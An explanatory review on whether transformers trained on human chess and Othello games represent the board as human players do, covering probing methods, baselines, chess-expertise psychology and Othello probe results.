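# Do models trained on human game play track what human players track? Evidence from probing

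## What does it mean for a model to track what a player tracks?

Some neural networks learn to play a game only by predicting what people did in it. Their training data are records of human play, such as move lists from chess websites or gameplay video, and nothing in the training rewards winning. These imitation-trained models can make legal and even sensible moves although nobody gave them the rules. Researchers have therefore tested whether the networks' internal activity represents the position on the board, the threats in it and its likely continuation. Their main tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a chosen fact about the game from that internal activity. Human players also keep a picture of the game in mind from move to move, usually partial and sometimes mistaken, but a network could predict their moves well without representing anything similar.

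The comparison matters for AI safety because an agent without language cannot explain its actions, so its overseers depend on reading its internal state. Board games can be used to test how reliable such readings are, since anyone can check them against the rules.

### From a move list to a prediction

Each training example consists of the moves of a human game up to some point. In chess, for instance, the network might receive the moves 1.e4 e5 2.Qh5 Nc6 3.Bc4 Nf6 and output a probability for each possible next move. Training then adjusts the network's weights to make the move the human actually played more probable. It does this by reducing −log p(m), where p(m) is the probability the network gave to the human's move m, and the formula is the same whether that move was brilliant or a blunder.

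The networks receive only written moves, never a picture of the board. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021) wrote each move as a starting square and an ending square, so the opening above becomes e2e4 e7e5 d1h5 b8c6 f1c4 g8f6, and treated every square name as one token (one unit of input). *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) kept ordinary chess notation and trained networks to predict it one character at a time, on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used Othello, a simpler game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's, with one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can put a disc. It trained one network on about 140,000 championship games and another on 20 million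 games of random legal moves, and the difference between human and random games matters a good deal.

All of these networks are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The network first looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. Each vector has 512 entries in the networks of Li and colleagues and of Karvonen. A layer then updates every vector in two steps. An attention step mixes in information only from vectors at earlier points in the sequence, and then a small feed-forward network transforms each result separately. The networks have 8 or 16 layers, each working on the output of the one before. Finally, a linear map turns the last vector into one score per possible token, and the network converts these scores into probabilities.

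Activations are the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. After layer 5, for instance, the vector at the end of 3...Nf6 is a list of 512 unlabeled numbers. Anything the network computes about the position and uses to predict White's fourth move has to pass through vectors like this one.

The training procedure does not require a network to represent the board. The network might rely on what Li and colleagues call surface statistics, for example that the tokens for a queen on h5 and a bishop on c4 often come shortly before a capture on f7. Or it might build a world model, an internal representation of the state of the game and of how moves change it. Toshniwal and colleagues explain that a world model would help because, to produce a legal move, a network has to infer whose turn it is, locate both sides' pieces, select one that can move and send it to a permitted square.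 Matching the human's actual choice also takes some grasp of strategy.

### Why board games, and what a probe is

A short program can replay a list of chess moves and output the contents of every square, the side to move, and the castling and en passant rights. These make up the board state, which is everything needed to determine the legal moves. Researchers can therefore get exact labels for millions of positions without human annotators, whereas nobody can write down the complete state of the world that a newspaper article describes. Wrong predictions are also informative, since Toshniwal and colleagues could check whether a wrong prediction was at least legal and, if it was not, analyse the error automatically.

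*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of probing in language research, describes the general method. The researcher runs a trained model on many inputs and stores its activations at some layer. A separate classifier, the probe, is then trained to predict a property of interest from those activations, without changing the model's weights. In chess, the property might be what is on the square f7.

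A linear probe has the form softmax(Wx), where x is the activation vector and W is a table of weights with one set for each possible answer. Karvonen distinguishes 13 answers for a chess square: empty, or one of six piece types in either of two colours. Multiplying W by x gives each answer a score s, which is a weighted sum of the 512 activations. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by the rule p(k) = exp(s(k)) / Σ exp(s(j)), where the sum runs over all 13 answers. Karvonen fitted a separate W for every square and every layer, so the probe's output for f7 at a given layer depends on 512 × 13 = 6,656 weights. Li and colleagues also fitted nonlinear probes, which have an extra layer between the activations and the answer and can therefore compute combinations of activations that no single weighted sum can express.

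One precaution against inflated scores is to test probes on held-out games. Karvonen fitted the probes to 10,000 games and scored them on another 10,000, none of which had appeared in the network's training data. Li and colleagues split pairs of activations and labels at random, using 80 percent for fitting and 20 percent for testing. This test is less strict because positions from the same game can appear in both sets.

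The other precaution is to compare the probe with a baseline. In the example opening, six moves have changed the contents of 12 squares, so a classifier that ignored the activations and always gave the starting position would still get 52 of 64 squares right, or 81 percent. A common baseline is the same kind of probe fitted to a network with random weights. In Karvonen's experiments, this probe classified about 75 percent of squares correctly. In Othello, where always guessing "empty" gives an error rate of 47 percent, linear probes on a random network had an error rate of 27 to 29 percent. The activations of an untrained network still contain a good deal of information about the moves it received, so only the margin above this baseline can count as evidence of learning.

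Toshniwal and colleagues tested whether a network tracks the board without adding a classifier. After the six moves of the example and the single token h5, the network predicts a destination for the queen. The prediction f7 would be legal, while h8 would suggest that the network was no longer tracking the pawn on h7, which blocks the queen's path. They noted that a predicted destination reflects the network's information about both where the pieces are and where players like to put them. To separate the two, they added piece letters to some of the training moves, so that a prompt such as N would make the network output the square of a knight.

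### Five levels of state in one position

After 1.e4 e5 2.Qh5 Nc6 3.Bc4 Nf6, White mates with 4.Qxf7. The king cannot take the queen because the bishop on c4 protects it, and no other black piece can reach f7. This position contains five kinds of thing that a player might keep in mind.

| Level | After 3...Nf6 | Where a label for a probe can come from |
|---|---|---|
| Piece placement | White queen on h5 and bishop on c4; Black king on e8 and knights on c6 and f6; all 32 pieces still on the board | The rules: a program replays the moves |
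| Relations | Queen and bishop both attack f7; only the king defends it; the knight on f6 attacks the queen | The rules, with some further computation |
| Evaluation | White wins at once, although material is equal | A chess engine, or the result of the game |
| Expected continuation | 4.Qxf7 mate | The move that the human made, or an engine's choice |
| Beliefs about the opponent | White may take Black for a beginner who overlooked the threat | No exact source; the opponent's rating is a stand-in |

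Relations, evaluation and the best continuation are derived quantities, meaning that they follow from the board state and matter for play. Their labels become less clear-cut further down the table. Everyone who knows the rules agrees on what attacks f7. An evaluation depends on how it is measured, and a probe for material balance would indicate equality in a position that White is about to win. The continuation could reasonably be labelled with either the best move or the move a player is likely to make, since a beginner with White may simply move the attacked queen to safety, and an imitation-trained model learns from such players' moves. Beliefs about the opponent do not follow from the position. Karvonen's data include each player's Elo rating, an estimate of strength based on results, and a researcher can train a probe to predict it. However, an opponent's rating may differ from what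 the other player believes about their strength.

The two players also differ in what they have in mind. Black, who has just played 3...Nf6, very probably had the attack on the queen in mind and missed the one on f7. White may have had f7 in mind since the second move. The board state is the same for both, and the game record doesn't contain either player's internal state, meaning what the player has in mind about the game at that moment.

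### Three standards of resemblance

The claim that a model tracks a quantity that a player tracks can mean three things, each stricter than the one before: that a probe can decode the quantity from the model's activations (decodability), that the model uses it (use), or that the model's version has the same gaps and errors as the player's (shared error).

Philosophers have made similar distinctions when asking when a network represents something. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes as a first criterion that a pattern of activations carry information about the property, which is close to decodability. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, adopts nearly the same condition and states it as mutual information, I(X,Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). H(X) is the average surprise in learning the value of X, and H(X|Y) is the average surprise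 that remains once Y is known. If X is whether a white bishop is on c4 and Y is the activation vector, complete information means that knowing Y leaves no surprise about X.

But a system can carry information that it doesn't use. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink in stock at the factory where it was printed, but a driver who navigates by the map uses only the information about the streets. Both philosophers therefore require that the system's behaviour depend on the information. The test for use is an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations. Suppose a researcher erases the bishop on c4 from the activations but leaves the move list unchanged. On the altered board, 4.Qxf7 is still legal, but the king can take the queen. If the network uses the bishop's location to choose moves, the probability of 4.Qxf7 should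 fall. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) likewise treats probes as the main support for the claim that information is present, and interventions as the main support for the claim that the network uses it.

Neither philosopher's account requires the model and the player to share errors. One of Harding's criteria is that the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property, because researchers want to explain failures as well as successes. In one of Harding's invented examples, a language model rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and the proposed explanation is that it has treated "waltzes" as a verb. Yetman leaves this criterion out, arguing that whether a representation is correct does not by itself explain success or failure. For example, a driver who keeps to the highways can navigate as well with a map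 that shows only the highways correctly as with a perfect map.

That dispute is about what counts as a representation. A comparison with human players requires more than the possibility of error. It requires that the model errs where the player errs. Yetman's driver shows why good predictions cannot establish this, since two different maps can produce the same journey. Suppose a network gives Black's third move, 3...Nf6, a high probability. Its activations might lack the double attack on f7, as Black's picture of the game presumably did. Or they might represent the whole attack, along with an estimate that players of this strength tend to overlook it. The prediction is the same in both cases, but the network shares the player's error only in the first. A model could therefore do very well on decodability and use but fail on shared error because it represents the board too accurately.

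### What a probe cannot show

A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe found. Belinkov attributes this to how probes are trained. The model and the probe are trained separately, and the model's own task plays no part once the researcher has stored the activations. The evidence Belinkov reviews from language models is mixed. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe for the grammatical number of a verb's subject to alter a model's activations, and the model then did better on sentences designed to test agreement. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed properties such as parts of speech from a model's activations and found that removing a property with a high probe score did not necessarily cause a large loss in performance. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) showed that a probe can detect a property that is useless for the task the model was trained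 on. In chess, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) concluded in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* that the boards their probes extracted had no causal role in most of their chess models.

A strong probe may also compute the answer itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, observed that if a representation loses none of the input, an expressive enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. Probing is especially vulnerable to this problem in board games because the moves fully determine the board, which is also why researchers have perfect labels. If the activations merely preserved the moves, a sufficiently powerful probe could reconstruct the board from them even if the network had never computed it.

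Hewitt and Liang's remedy is the control task. They assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag fixed wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them, so its accuracy on the control task measures how much it can learn on its own. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe on the activations of ELMo, a language model, scored 97.2 percent on part-of-speech tagging and 71.2 percent on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The second probe's tagging accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe can memorise much more on its own.

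Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probing needs controls but objected to control tasks. In such a task the word "love" is always a noun or always a verb, which makes the task unlike language, and the best solution is pure memorisation. They also argued, as Belinkov reports, that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information a representation holds. But no representation can hold more information about a target than the input does, and in board games the input is a list of moves that already determines the board completely. A perfect score from an unlimited probe would then show only that the network had kept the information in the moves.

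It is more useful to measure how little work remains after the network has finished. Karvonen justifies linear probes on this basis, arguing that the board is not a linear function of the moves, so a probe that can only weigh and add will succeed only if the network has already done the conversion. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), which probes language models for the type of opponent they face in repeated games, keeps its main probes linear for a similar reason. The argument applies equally to derived quantities. Whether the queen attacks f7 depends on the queen's square and on every square in between being empty, and a nonlinear probe could work that out from a plain list of piece locations.

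Control tasks do not transfer easily to whole positions. Belinkov notes that they suit properties of single words, which recur across texts. Chess positions seldom recur after the opening, and when Karvonen checked 100 of the chess network's games, all of them had diverged from the training data by the tenth turn. Work on games therefore relies on the untrained baseline. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, suggests a more exacting comparison, with a floor (what simple inputs predict) and a ceiling (what the full input can predict). The informative figure is the share of the gap that the probe recovers, (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor). Garg states this mainly for explained variance, but the arithmetic works for accuracy too. In the f7 example, with the starting position as the floor at 81 percent and the ceiling at 100, a probe with 90 percent accuracy recovers about 47 percent of the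 gap.

Floors and ceilings depend on the data. In Garg's test case, a statistical estimation task, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed, but the share of the gap between floor and ceiling that it recovered rose from 0.78 to 0.82. Relative to what the new data allowed, the model's activations were as informative as before. For the same reason, it is hard to compare raw scores between human and random games, or between openings and endgames. Garg also re-examined four well-known probing studies, including one on the Othello board, and found that some of their claims still hold when measured against a floor computed from the input text, while the text itself largely explains others.

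Finally, as Belinkov stresses, the researcher has to choose the property beforehand, and a low score may mean only that the network divides things up differently from the labels. The choice also biases comparisons with people. Labels for chess probes come from rules, engines and ratings, so they describe the position as it is and don't record what a player overlooks, such as Black's failure to look at f7.

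## What do human players keep in mind during a game?

Researchers can read a network's activations directly, but they have to infer what a human player has in mind from what the player recalls, looks at, says and does, and from how long each answer takes. Eighty years of such studies, most of them on chess, suggest that players track some parts of a position better than others. Strong players remember groups of pieces that they know from earlier games, and they notice some attacks without trying. Psychologists agree less about how far ahead players look and how much of their strength comes from doing so.

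### Remembering a position

The best-known method is to show players a position for a few seconds, hide it, and ask them to rebuild it from memory. Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist who began this research in the 1940s, found that masters and grandmasters could put back about 23 or 24 of 25 pieces after five seconds or less. Performance dropped sharply below master level. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated the experiment with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. In middlegame positions with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly after one five-second view, the amateur eight and the beginner four. The gap was smaller in endgames with 12 to 15 pieces, where they averaged about eight, seven and four.

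Chase and Simon also took real positions and scattered the pieces over the board at random. The master then did no better than the others, and all three recalled fewer pieces than the beginner had recalled from real positions. The master's advantage therefore depended on something about real positions, not simply on a better memory.

Their explanation is that players store chunks, familiar groups of pieces that each take up only one place in short-term memory. If short-term memory has room for about five items and a master remembers 20 pieces, each item must stand for four or five pieces. Short-term memory would hold only a label for each chunk, and the player would use the label to retrieve the pieces from long-term memory.

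Chase and Simon timed the gaps between the pieces a player put down and treated a gap of more than two seconds as a boundary between chunks. They checked this rule with a second task, in which the players copied a position that stayed in view. Pieces a player placed after a single glance were related in much the same ways as pieces placed in quick succession from memory. The researchers recorded five relations: attack, defence, adjacency, same colour and same type. About 32 percent of all possible pairs on the boards had none of these relations, but such pairs made up only 3 percent of successive placements within a glance. Most of the master's chunks were stock patterns, such as chains of pawns or the pieces around a castled king.

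The results fitted the theory only in part. As expected, the master's first chunk in a middlegame position was larger than the beginner's, averaging 3.8 pieces against 2.4. But the master also recalled more chunks per position, 7.7 against 5.3, whereas all three players should have recalled the same number if everyone's short-term memory has the same capacity. *Five Seconds or Sixty?* cites experiments in which a distracting task did little harm to masters' recall, and others in which masters recalled several boards shown one after another. Neither should be possible with a small short-term store. *Expert Chess Memory*, which repeated the chunking experiments with different apparatus, confirmed the two-second boundary but found that masters used much larger chunks than the master in the 1973 study. It therefore extends the theory with templates, large structures in long-term memory that supplement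 the smaller chunks. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* illustrates such high-level knowledge with an expert who recognises a complex position as a particular variation of the Italian opening in which White is pressing on the white squares.

Masters also keep a small advantage on random boards, contrary to the claim that they lose all of it. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments in which players saw random positions for ten seconds or less. In 12 of them, the strongest group recalled more pieces than the weakest. The exception was Chase and Simon's own experiment, which had three players. If skill made no difference, each experiment would be equally likely to favor either group, and the probability of at least 12 favoring the strongest would be (13 + 1) / 2^13, or about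 0.0017. The effect is about one extra piece for every 400 Elo points, compared with about five extra pieces on real positions. Most of the individual experiments had too few players to detect such a small effect reliably.

Gobet and Simon favor the explanation that masters recall random positions better than weaker players because they know more chunks, and so find more of them on a random board by chance. In their computer simulations, recall of random positions rose with the logarithm of the number of chunks the program had learned. Guessing probably doesn't explain the difference, since masters did not put down more wrong pieces than weaker players in the data that Gobet and Simon could check.

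These random boards differ from the random-game data used to train some networks. Scattering pieces at random usually produces an illegal position, such as one with a pawn on the first rank. No sequence of legal moves leads to such a position, so it cannot be given to a network that takes only moves as input. Random legal moves produce legal positions that look unlike anything from human play. The recall experiments did not test positions of this kind, but their results suggest that people would remember them poorly.

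Gobet and Simon count a 1984 study of Othello players by Wolff, Mitchell and Frey among the replications of the chess result. Experts recalled meaningful positions better than non-players did, but were no better on random ones. The experts also learned the sequence of moves in a game much faster and grouped the discs differently. These results are useful for comparison with the Othello networks of Li and colleagues, although comparing experts with non-players cannot show how recall changes as a player improves.

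Recall scores also include guesses. After the players in Chase and Simon's experiment had placed the pieces they remembered, they tried to work out where the rest ought to be, and the master did this most. De Groot had pointed out that a person could get more than 44 percent of the pieces right by always setting up the average position from master games. Recall scores therefore need to be compared with a floor, just as probe scores do. If the 44 percent also applied to Chase and Simon's middlegame positions, the master's score of 62 percent would be only about a third of the way from the floor to perfect recall. The beginner scored 18 percent, well below 44 percent, because a beginner doesn't know what an average master position looks like.

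Based on these guesses, a strong player's errors probably tend to put pieces where they usually go, so a model that shares those errors should misplace pieces in the same way.

Understanding seems to help memory as well. Chase and Simon's master complained that he couldn't get the "sense" of a position when an exchange of pieces was in progress. On nine new positions with no exchange under way, his score rose from 62 to 81 percent. He recognised four of the nine from known games but recalled these hardly better than the rest (83 against 79 percent). However, all these experiments measure what a player can take in from an unfamiliar board within seconds. A player who has followed a game from the first move has had much longer to build a picture of it, and can look at the board again at any time.

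### Noticing attacks

Attack was less prominent in recall than defence. In Chase and Simon's data, players recalled a piece together with the piece it attacked more often than chance only if the two stood on adjacent squares. Chase and Simon then picked out the 18 strongest attacks in the master's 14 positions, most of them aimed at the king. In 11 of these, the master recalled at least two of the attacking pieces in one chunk, but that chunk rarely included the piece under attack. In the example opening, White's queen and bishop both attack the pawn on f7. A master might store the queen and bishop as a unit without storing the pawn.

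Experiments on perception measure more directly how players see attacks. In *Visual Span in Expert Chess Players*, Reingold, Charness and colleagues (2001) showed 40 people a three-by-three board with a black king and one or two other pieces, and asked whether the king was in check. Experts took 0.86 seconds on average, intermediate players 1.09 and novices 1.21. Experts answered 15.9 percent of the trials without moving their eyes from the empty centre square, compared with 2.6 percent for intermediate players and 1.6 percent for novices. When experts moved their eyes, they looked at the spaces between pieces more often than the others did. They appear to have taken in the relation between the pieces without inspecting each one in turn.

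Experts may be unable to avoid noticing a check. *Chess Expertise Reflects Domain-specific Perceptual Processing* (Reingold and Sheridan, 2023) summarises experiments in which players saw two possible attackers and were told to judge whether a particular one gave check. Being told which piece to judge gave the experts no advantage, even though it left them less to look at. They also had trouble when that piece did not give check but the other one did. Psychologists call this kind of processing automatic.

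This skill depends partly on how the pieces look. In their own experiment, Reingold and Sheridan asked 18 experts and 24 novices to search six small boards for the one on which two pieces gave check at the same time. With ordinary chess symbols, experts took 3.6 seconds and novices 4.9. When letters replaced the symbols, experts took 4.8 seconds and novices 5.5, so the experts' lead shrank from 1.3 to 0.7 seconds although the chess problem was the same. A network that reads only moves has no counterpart to this part of human skill.

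Reaction times on tiny boards show that experts detect simple checks quickly. They provide little evidence about full games, in which dozens of pieces attack and defend each other, and they don't establish whether anyone registers every attack on a crowded board.

### Attending to part of the board

Reingold and colleagues also measured how much of a full board a player can take in with one look. They alternated a position with a copy in which one piece had changed, and 32 people had to find that piece. Grey blobs hid all the pieces outside a circular window that followed the player's gaze. The researchers looked for the smallest window that did not slow the player down. On real positions, experts needed a much larger window than intermediate players and novices, so they were using information from a larger area. When the researchers shuffled the pieces among the occupied squares, the difference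 disappeared.

Charness and colleagues (2001), cited in *Deep learning investigation for chess player attention prediction* (Le Louedec, Guntz and colleagues, 2019), found that experts looked at relevant pieces much more often than intermediate players did, and also looked more often at empty squares. This fits the idea that players work with a simplified picture of the position, which includes the pieces that matter for the decision and leaves much of the rest vague. The evidence is indirect, because a player may remember a rook in the corner without looking at it again.

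Gaze has other limits. Chase and Simon noted that it shows roughly where the eye is pointing, but not which pieces a player sees at the edge of vision or what information the player takes from them. Gaze reveals least about which pieces experts have registered, because experts take in so much from a single point and often look between the pieces.

Averaging can hide individual differences too. Le Louedec and colleagues trained a network to predict where players look, using recordings of 30 people solving chess problems. Each person's gaze map was too sparse for training, so they averaged all the players' maps for each problem. The result shows what a mixed group of beginners, intermediate players and experts tends to look at, but not what any one player overlooked.

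### Playing without a board

In blindfold chess, a player hears the opponent's moves and must keep the position in mind without seeing the board. This is the closest human counterpart to a network that receives only a list of moves. *Chess as a Behavioral Model* (2013), citing a research review by Hearst and Knott, reports that masters who can play many blindfold games at once have no better general memory than the average person. It also reports that some of the strongest masters find the sight of the board more distracting than helpful when they think ahead, perhaps because it shows the present position while they are trying to picture a later one.

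Laboratory versions of the task suggest that strong players rely on more than familiar patterns. Gobet and Simon describe an experiment by Saariluoma, who dictated real and random positions at a rate of one piece every two or four seconds. Stronger players recalled more of both kinds. In another study by Saariluoma, masters were better than novices at deciding whether a square such as e4 was black or white. Masters seem to know the geometry of the board well enough to use it without seeing the board.

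But some forms of the mental board are harder to use than others. In *Mental Imagery and Chunks*, Gobet briefly showed 36 players, from weak amateurs to grandmasters, positions in which the pieces stood on the intersections between squares. They recalled these much less well than ordinary positions. CHREST, a computer model of chess memory, had predicted this. It assumes that players must move each piece back to the middle of its square in their mind's eye, one at a time, before they can recognise any chunks. If that is right, people change a mental picture piece by piece, and the changes take time.

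These results show that strong players can hold a position in mind without a board. They don't include the share of squares a blindfold player gets wrong after 30 moves, which is the figure needed for comparison with a probe's accuracy. Researchers could measure this by stopping a blindfold game and asking the player what stands on each square. Attempts to play illegal moves would also be a sign of errors in the player's mental board, as they are in a network.

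### Looking ahead

De Groot asked players to think aloud while they chose a move. Chase and Simon report that he found no large differences between masters and weaker players in how deeply they looked or how many moves they considered, though masters perhaps considered fewer. Weaker players, however, spent much of their time on the consequences of bad moves. Reingold and colleagues cite an estimate that a grandmaster examines perhaps 100 positions in a few minutes of search, whereas chess programs examine millions.

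Think-aloud reports are probably incomplete. Chase and Simon argued that players take in the board too quickly to describe how they do it, and that they may have no conscious access to the process. A report can include the lines a player worked through deliberately but omit a move the player rejected at a glance.

A newer method is to write a program that plans in a particular way and compare its answers with people's. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with 121 board games related to tic-tac-toe, almost all of them new to the participants. In one experiment, 238 people read the rules, saw an empty board and estimated the probability of a draw (d) and the probability that the first player would win if there was no draw (w). If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the first player's expected payoff is (1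 − d)(2w − 1). For example, someone who estimates d at 20 percent and w at 75 percent expects a payoff of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

The researchers' program makes its own estimate by playing a few games against itself. At each turn it looks one move ahead and scores every possible move by how far it advances the player's own goal and how much it obstructs the opponent's. It then uses the softmax function to pick a move at random, with higher-scoring moves more likely. With just six simulated games, the program's estimates accounted for 81 percent of the variation across games in people's average answers, close to the 82 percent maximum that the noise in those answers allowed.

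Programs that planned in other ways matched people less well. One that searched about five moves deep and used a more refined evaluation accounted for 65 percent of the variation, and one that moved at random accounted for 47 percent. The researchers also changed one component at a time and found that deeper search alone made the match worse. People's estimates were reasonable but not exact. In the 78 games for which the researchers could calculate the correct payoff, that payoff explained 62 percent of the variation in people's answers.

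A different procedure could produce the same estimates, as with Yetman's two maps, so a good match does not prove that people carry out these steps in their heads. These participants were also judging games they had never played. The same program generally captured how people chose their first moves in the new games, but experienced players may plan differently. Collins and colleagues based the five-move program on models that other researchers had used successfully for experts at a four-in-a-row game, which suggests that planning deepens with experience.

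### Patterns or calculation?

That suggestion is hard to reconcile with de Groot's finding that masters search no deeper than weaker players. The games may explain the difference, since a four-in-a-row game has far fewer kinds of pattern to learn than chess. The methods may also explain it, because a fitted program can detect calculation that a player never mentions aloud.

According to chunking theory, recognition guides a player's calculation: a familiar chunk brings a plausible move to mind, and the player then examines that move and a few others. Researchers disagree about whether recognition or calculation makes a master strong. Recall experiments alone cannot settle this, because they test memory for a position rather than the ability to find a good move in it. Gobet and Simon argued that experts' small advantage in recalling random boards counts against rival theories in which experts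 remember positions through high-level knowledge, since a random board has no deeper structure to which such knowledge could apply. This is a good argument about memory, but it doesn't show how much chunks contribute to the choice of a move.

The failures of recognition are better evidence that it affects thinking. In the Einstellung effect, a familiar solution comes to mind and keeps a player from finding a better one. Reingold and Sheridan list studies of this effect in chess alongside the experts' inability to ignore a check. A player in this state overlooks things because they know too much about similar positions, unlike a beginner, who knows too little. A model could share one of these kinds of gap with human players but not the other.

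The two accounts also differ on what a player keeps in mind. If players choose moves mainly by recognition, they keep in mind groups of pieces and one or two candidate moves. If they rely mainly on calculation, they also keep in mind positions that have not yet arisen. The table lists what people appear to track and how a researcher could look for the same thing in a model.

| What players track | How completely | How to test a model |
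|---|---|---|
| Piece placement | After five seconds, masters recall about 60 to 95 percent of the pieces and a beginner 18 to 33 percent; some masters can play without a board | Probe every square, and check whether wrong answers lean towards the usual arrangement |
| Familiar groups | Strong players recall more and larger groups; almost no advantage on random boards | Check whether the model loses the pieces of a familiar group together |
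| Attacks | Experts detect a check automatically on tiny boards; evidence for full boards is thinner | Probe for attacks, including those with no bearing on the next move |
| Relevant parts of the board | Experts look more at relevant pieces; what they retain of the rest is unclear | Compare probe accuracy on squares that matter for the next move with accuracy elsewhere |
| Future moves | About one move ahead in unfamiliar games; depth among experts is disputed | Probe for moves beyond the next one, then intervene to see whether the model uses them |

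## Can the board be read out of a model trained only on moves?

Researchers have looked for piece placement in these networks more often than for anything else a player keeps in mind, and they can usually find it. Probes recover the contents of nearly every square from an Othello network trained on 20 million random games and from a chess network trained on 16 million human games. Results are weaker for networks trained on small collections of human games, and the reason is uncertain.

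The first evidence came from the predicted moves. Toshniwal and colleagues found that their chess network predicted legal moves with high accuracy, which would be hard without some record of where the pieces stood. Li and colleagues pointed out that this did not show what form the record takes. Legal predictions also cannot show whether a network tracks pieces that do not affect the next move. Li and colleagues therefore trained probes to read the board from the activations of their Othello networks.

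### Reading an Othello board

Othello suits this purpose because each move changes squares other than the one listed. A player must place each disc so that it traps a straight line of enemy discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. At the start, White has discs on D5 and E4, and Black has discs on D4 and E5. If Black opens with C5, the white disc on D5 turns black. The network receives only the token C5, not the rule for flipping discs.

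Li and colleagues first checked how often each network's top prediction was illegal in games it had not seen. The rate was 93.29 percent for an untrained network, 5.17 percent for the one trained on human games and 0.01 percent for the one trained on random games. To test whether memorisation could explain the trained networks' low rates, they trained another network on 20 million random games, none of which began with C5. That removed a quarter of the tree of possible games, but the network still predicted illegal moves only 0.02 percent of the time.

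They then fitted linear and nonlinear probes to every layer, with the labels black, white and empty. The table gives the percentage of squares each probe got wrong.

| Layer | Linear, untrained | Linear, human games | Linear, random games | Nonlinear, untrained | Nonlinear, human games | Nonlinear, random games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
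| 3 | 27.6 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

The linear probes did poorly. A position after n moves contains n + 4 discs, so on average over a whole game, about half of the squares are full. A probe that always told full squares from empty ones, but guessed the colour of each disc at random, would get about a quarter of the squares wrong. The linear probes on the human-game network did only slightly better, so they seem to have found where the discs were but very little about their colour.

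The nonlinear probes did much better. At the best layer, the probe on the random-game network got 1.7 percent of squares wrong, or about one square per position, while the probe on the human-game network got 9.4 percent wrong, or about six squares. The two probes closed 94 and 64 percent of the gap between the untrained baseline and a perfect score, respectively.

These figures do not establish whether the networks had computed the board, because a nonlinear probe can do some of that computation itself. A trained network might only store the moves in a form from which the probe can more easily compute the board, and the untrained baseline does not rule that out.

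Li and colleagues also sorted the squares by how long ago they had last changed. Probes of moderate size were less accurate on squares that had changed very recently or very long ago than on those in between. They suggest that the network takes a while to represent a change and later gradually loses that information. A human player would probably be surest about the latest change.

### Mine and yours instead of black and white

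The linear probes had failed because of their labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, fitted new linear probes to the same random-game network, but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the side to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The best accuracy rose from 75.0 to 99.6 percent, above the 98.7 percent of a nonlinear probe for colour. Their untrained baseline of about 35 percent is too low to be useful, since a probe that always answered "empty" would beat it. A better baseline is the 61.8 percent they obtained by guessing the most common colour for each square at each point in the game.

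Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found the same pattern in a network they had trained on random games. Linear probes for colour were between 74.9 and 75.8 percent accurate at all eight layers. Probes that classified pieces as "mine" or "yours" rose from 90.8 percent accuracy at the first layer to 99.5 percent at the sixth.

The opening move above shows how different the two frames are. Before Black plays C5, the discs on D4 and E5 are "mine" and those on D5 and E4 are "yours". Afterwards it is White's turn, so D4 and E5 become "yours" and E4 becomes "mine", although none of these discs has changed colour. The disc on D5 has changed colour but is still "yours". Each move changes the label of every disc already on the board except those it flips.

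Simple algebra explains why a linear probe can succeed in one frame and fail in the other. Let m be +1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours", and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. If c is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then c = m × t.

| Side to move | Disc | m | t | c = m × t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | +1 | +1 | +1 (black) |
| Black | yours | −1 | +1 | −1 (white) |
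| White | mine | +1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| White | yours | −1 | −1 | +1 (black) |

Suppose the activations contain m and t, and a linear probe computes the score am + bt + k, where a, b and k are fixed weights. To identify colour, the probe must give the two black discs positive scores and the two white discs negative scores. The black discs' scores are a + b + k and −a − b + k, which add up to 2k, so k must be positive. The white discs' scores are −a + b + k and a − b + k, which also add up to 2k, so k must be negative. No choice of weights satisfies both conditions.

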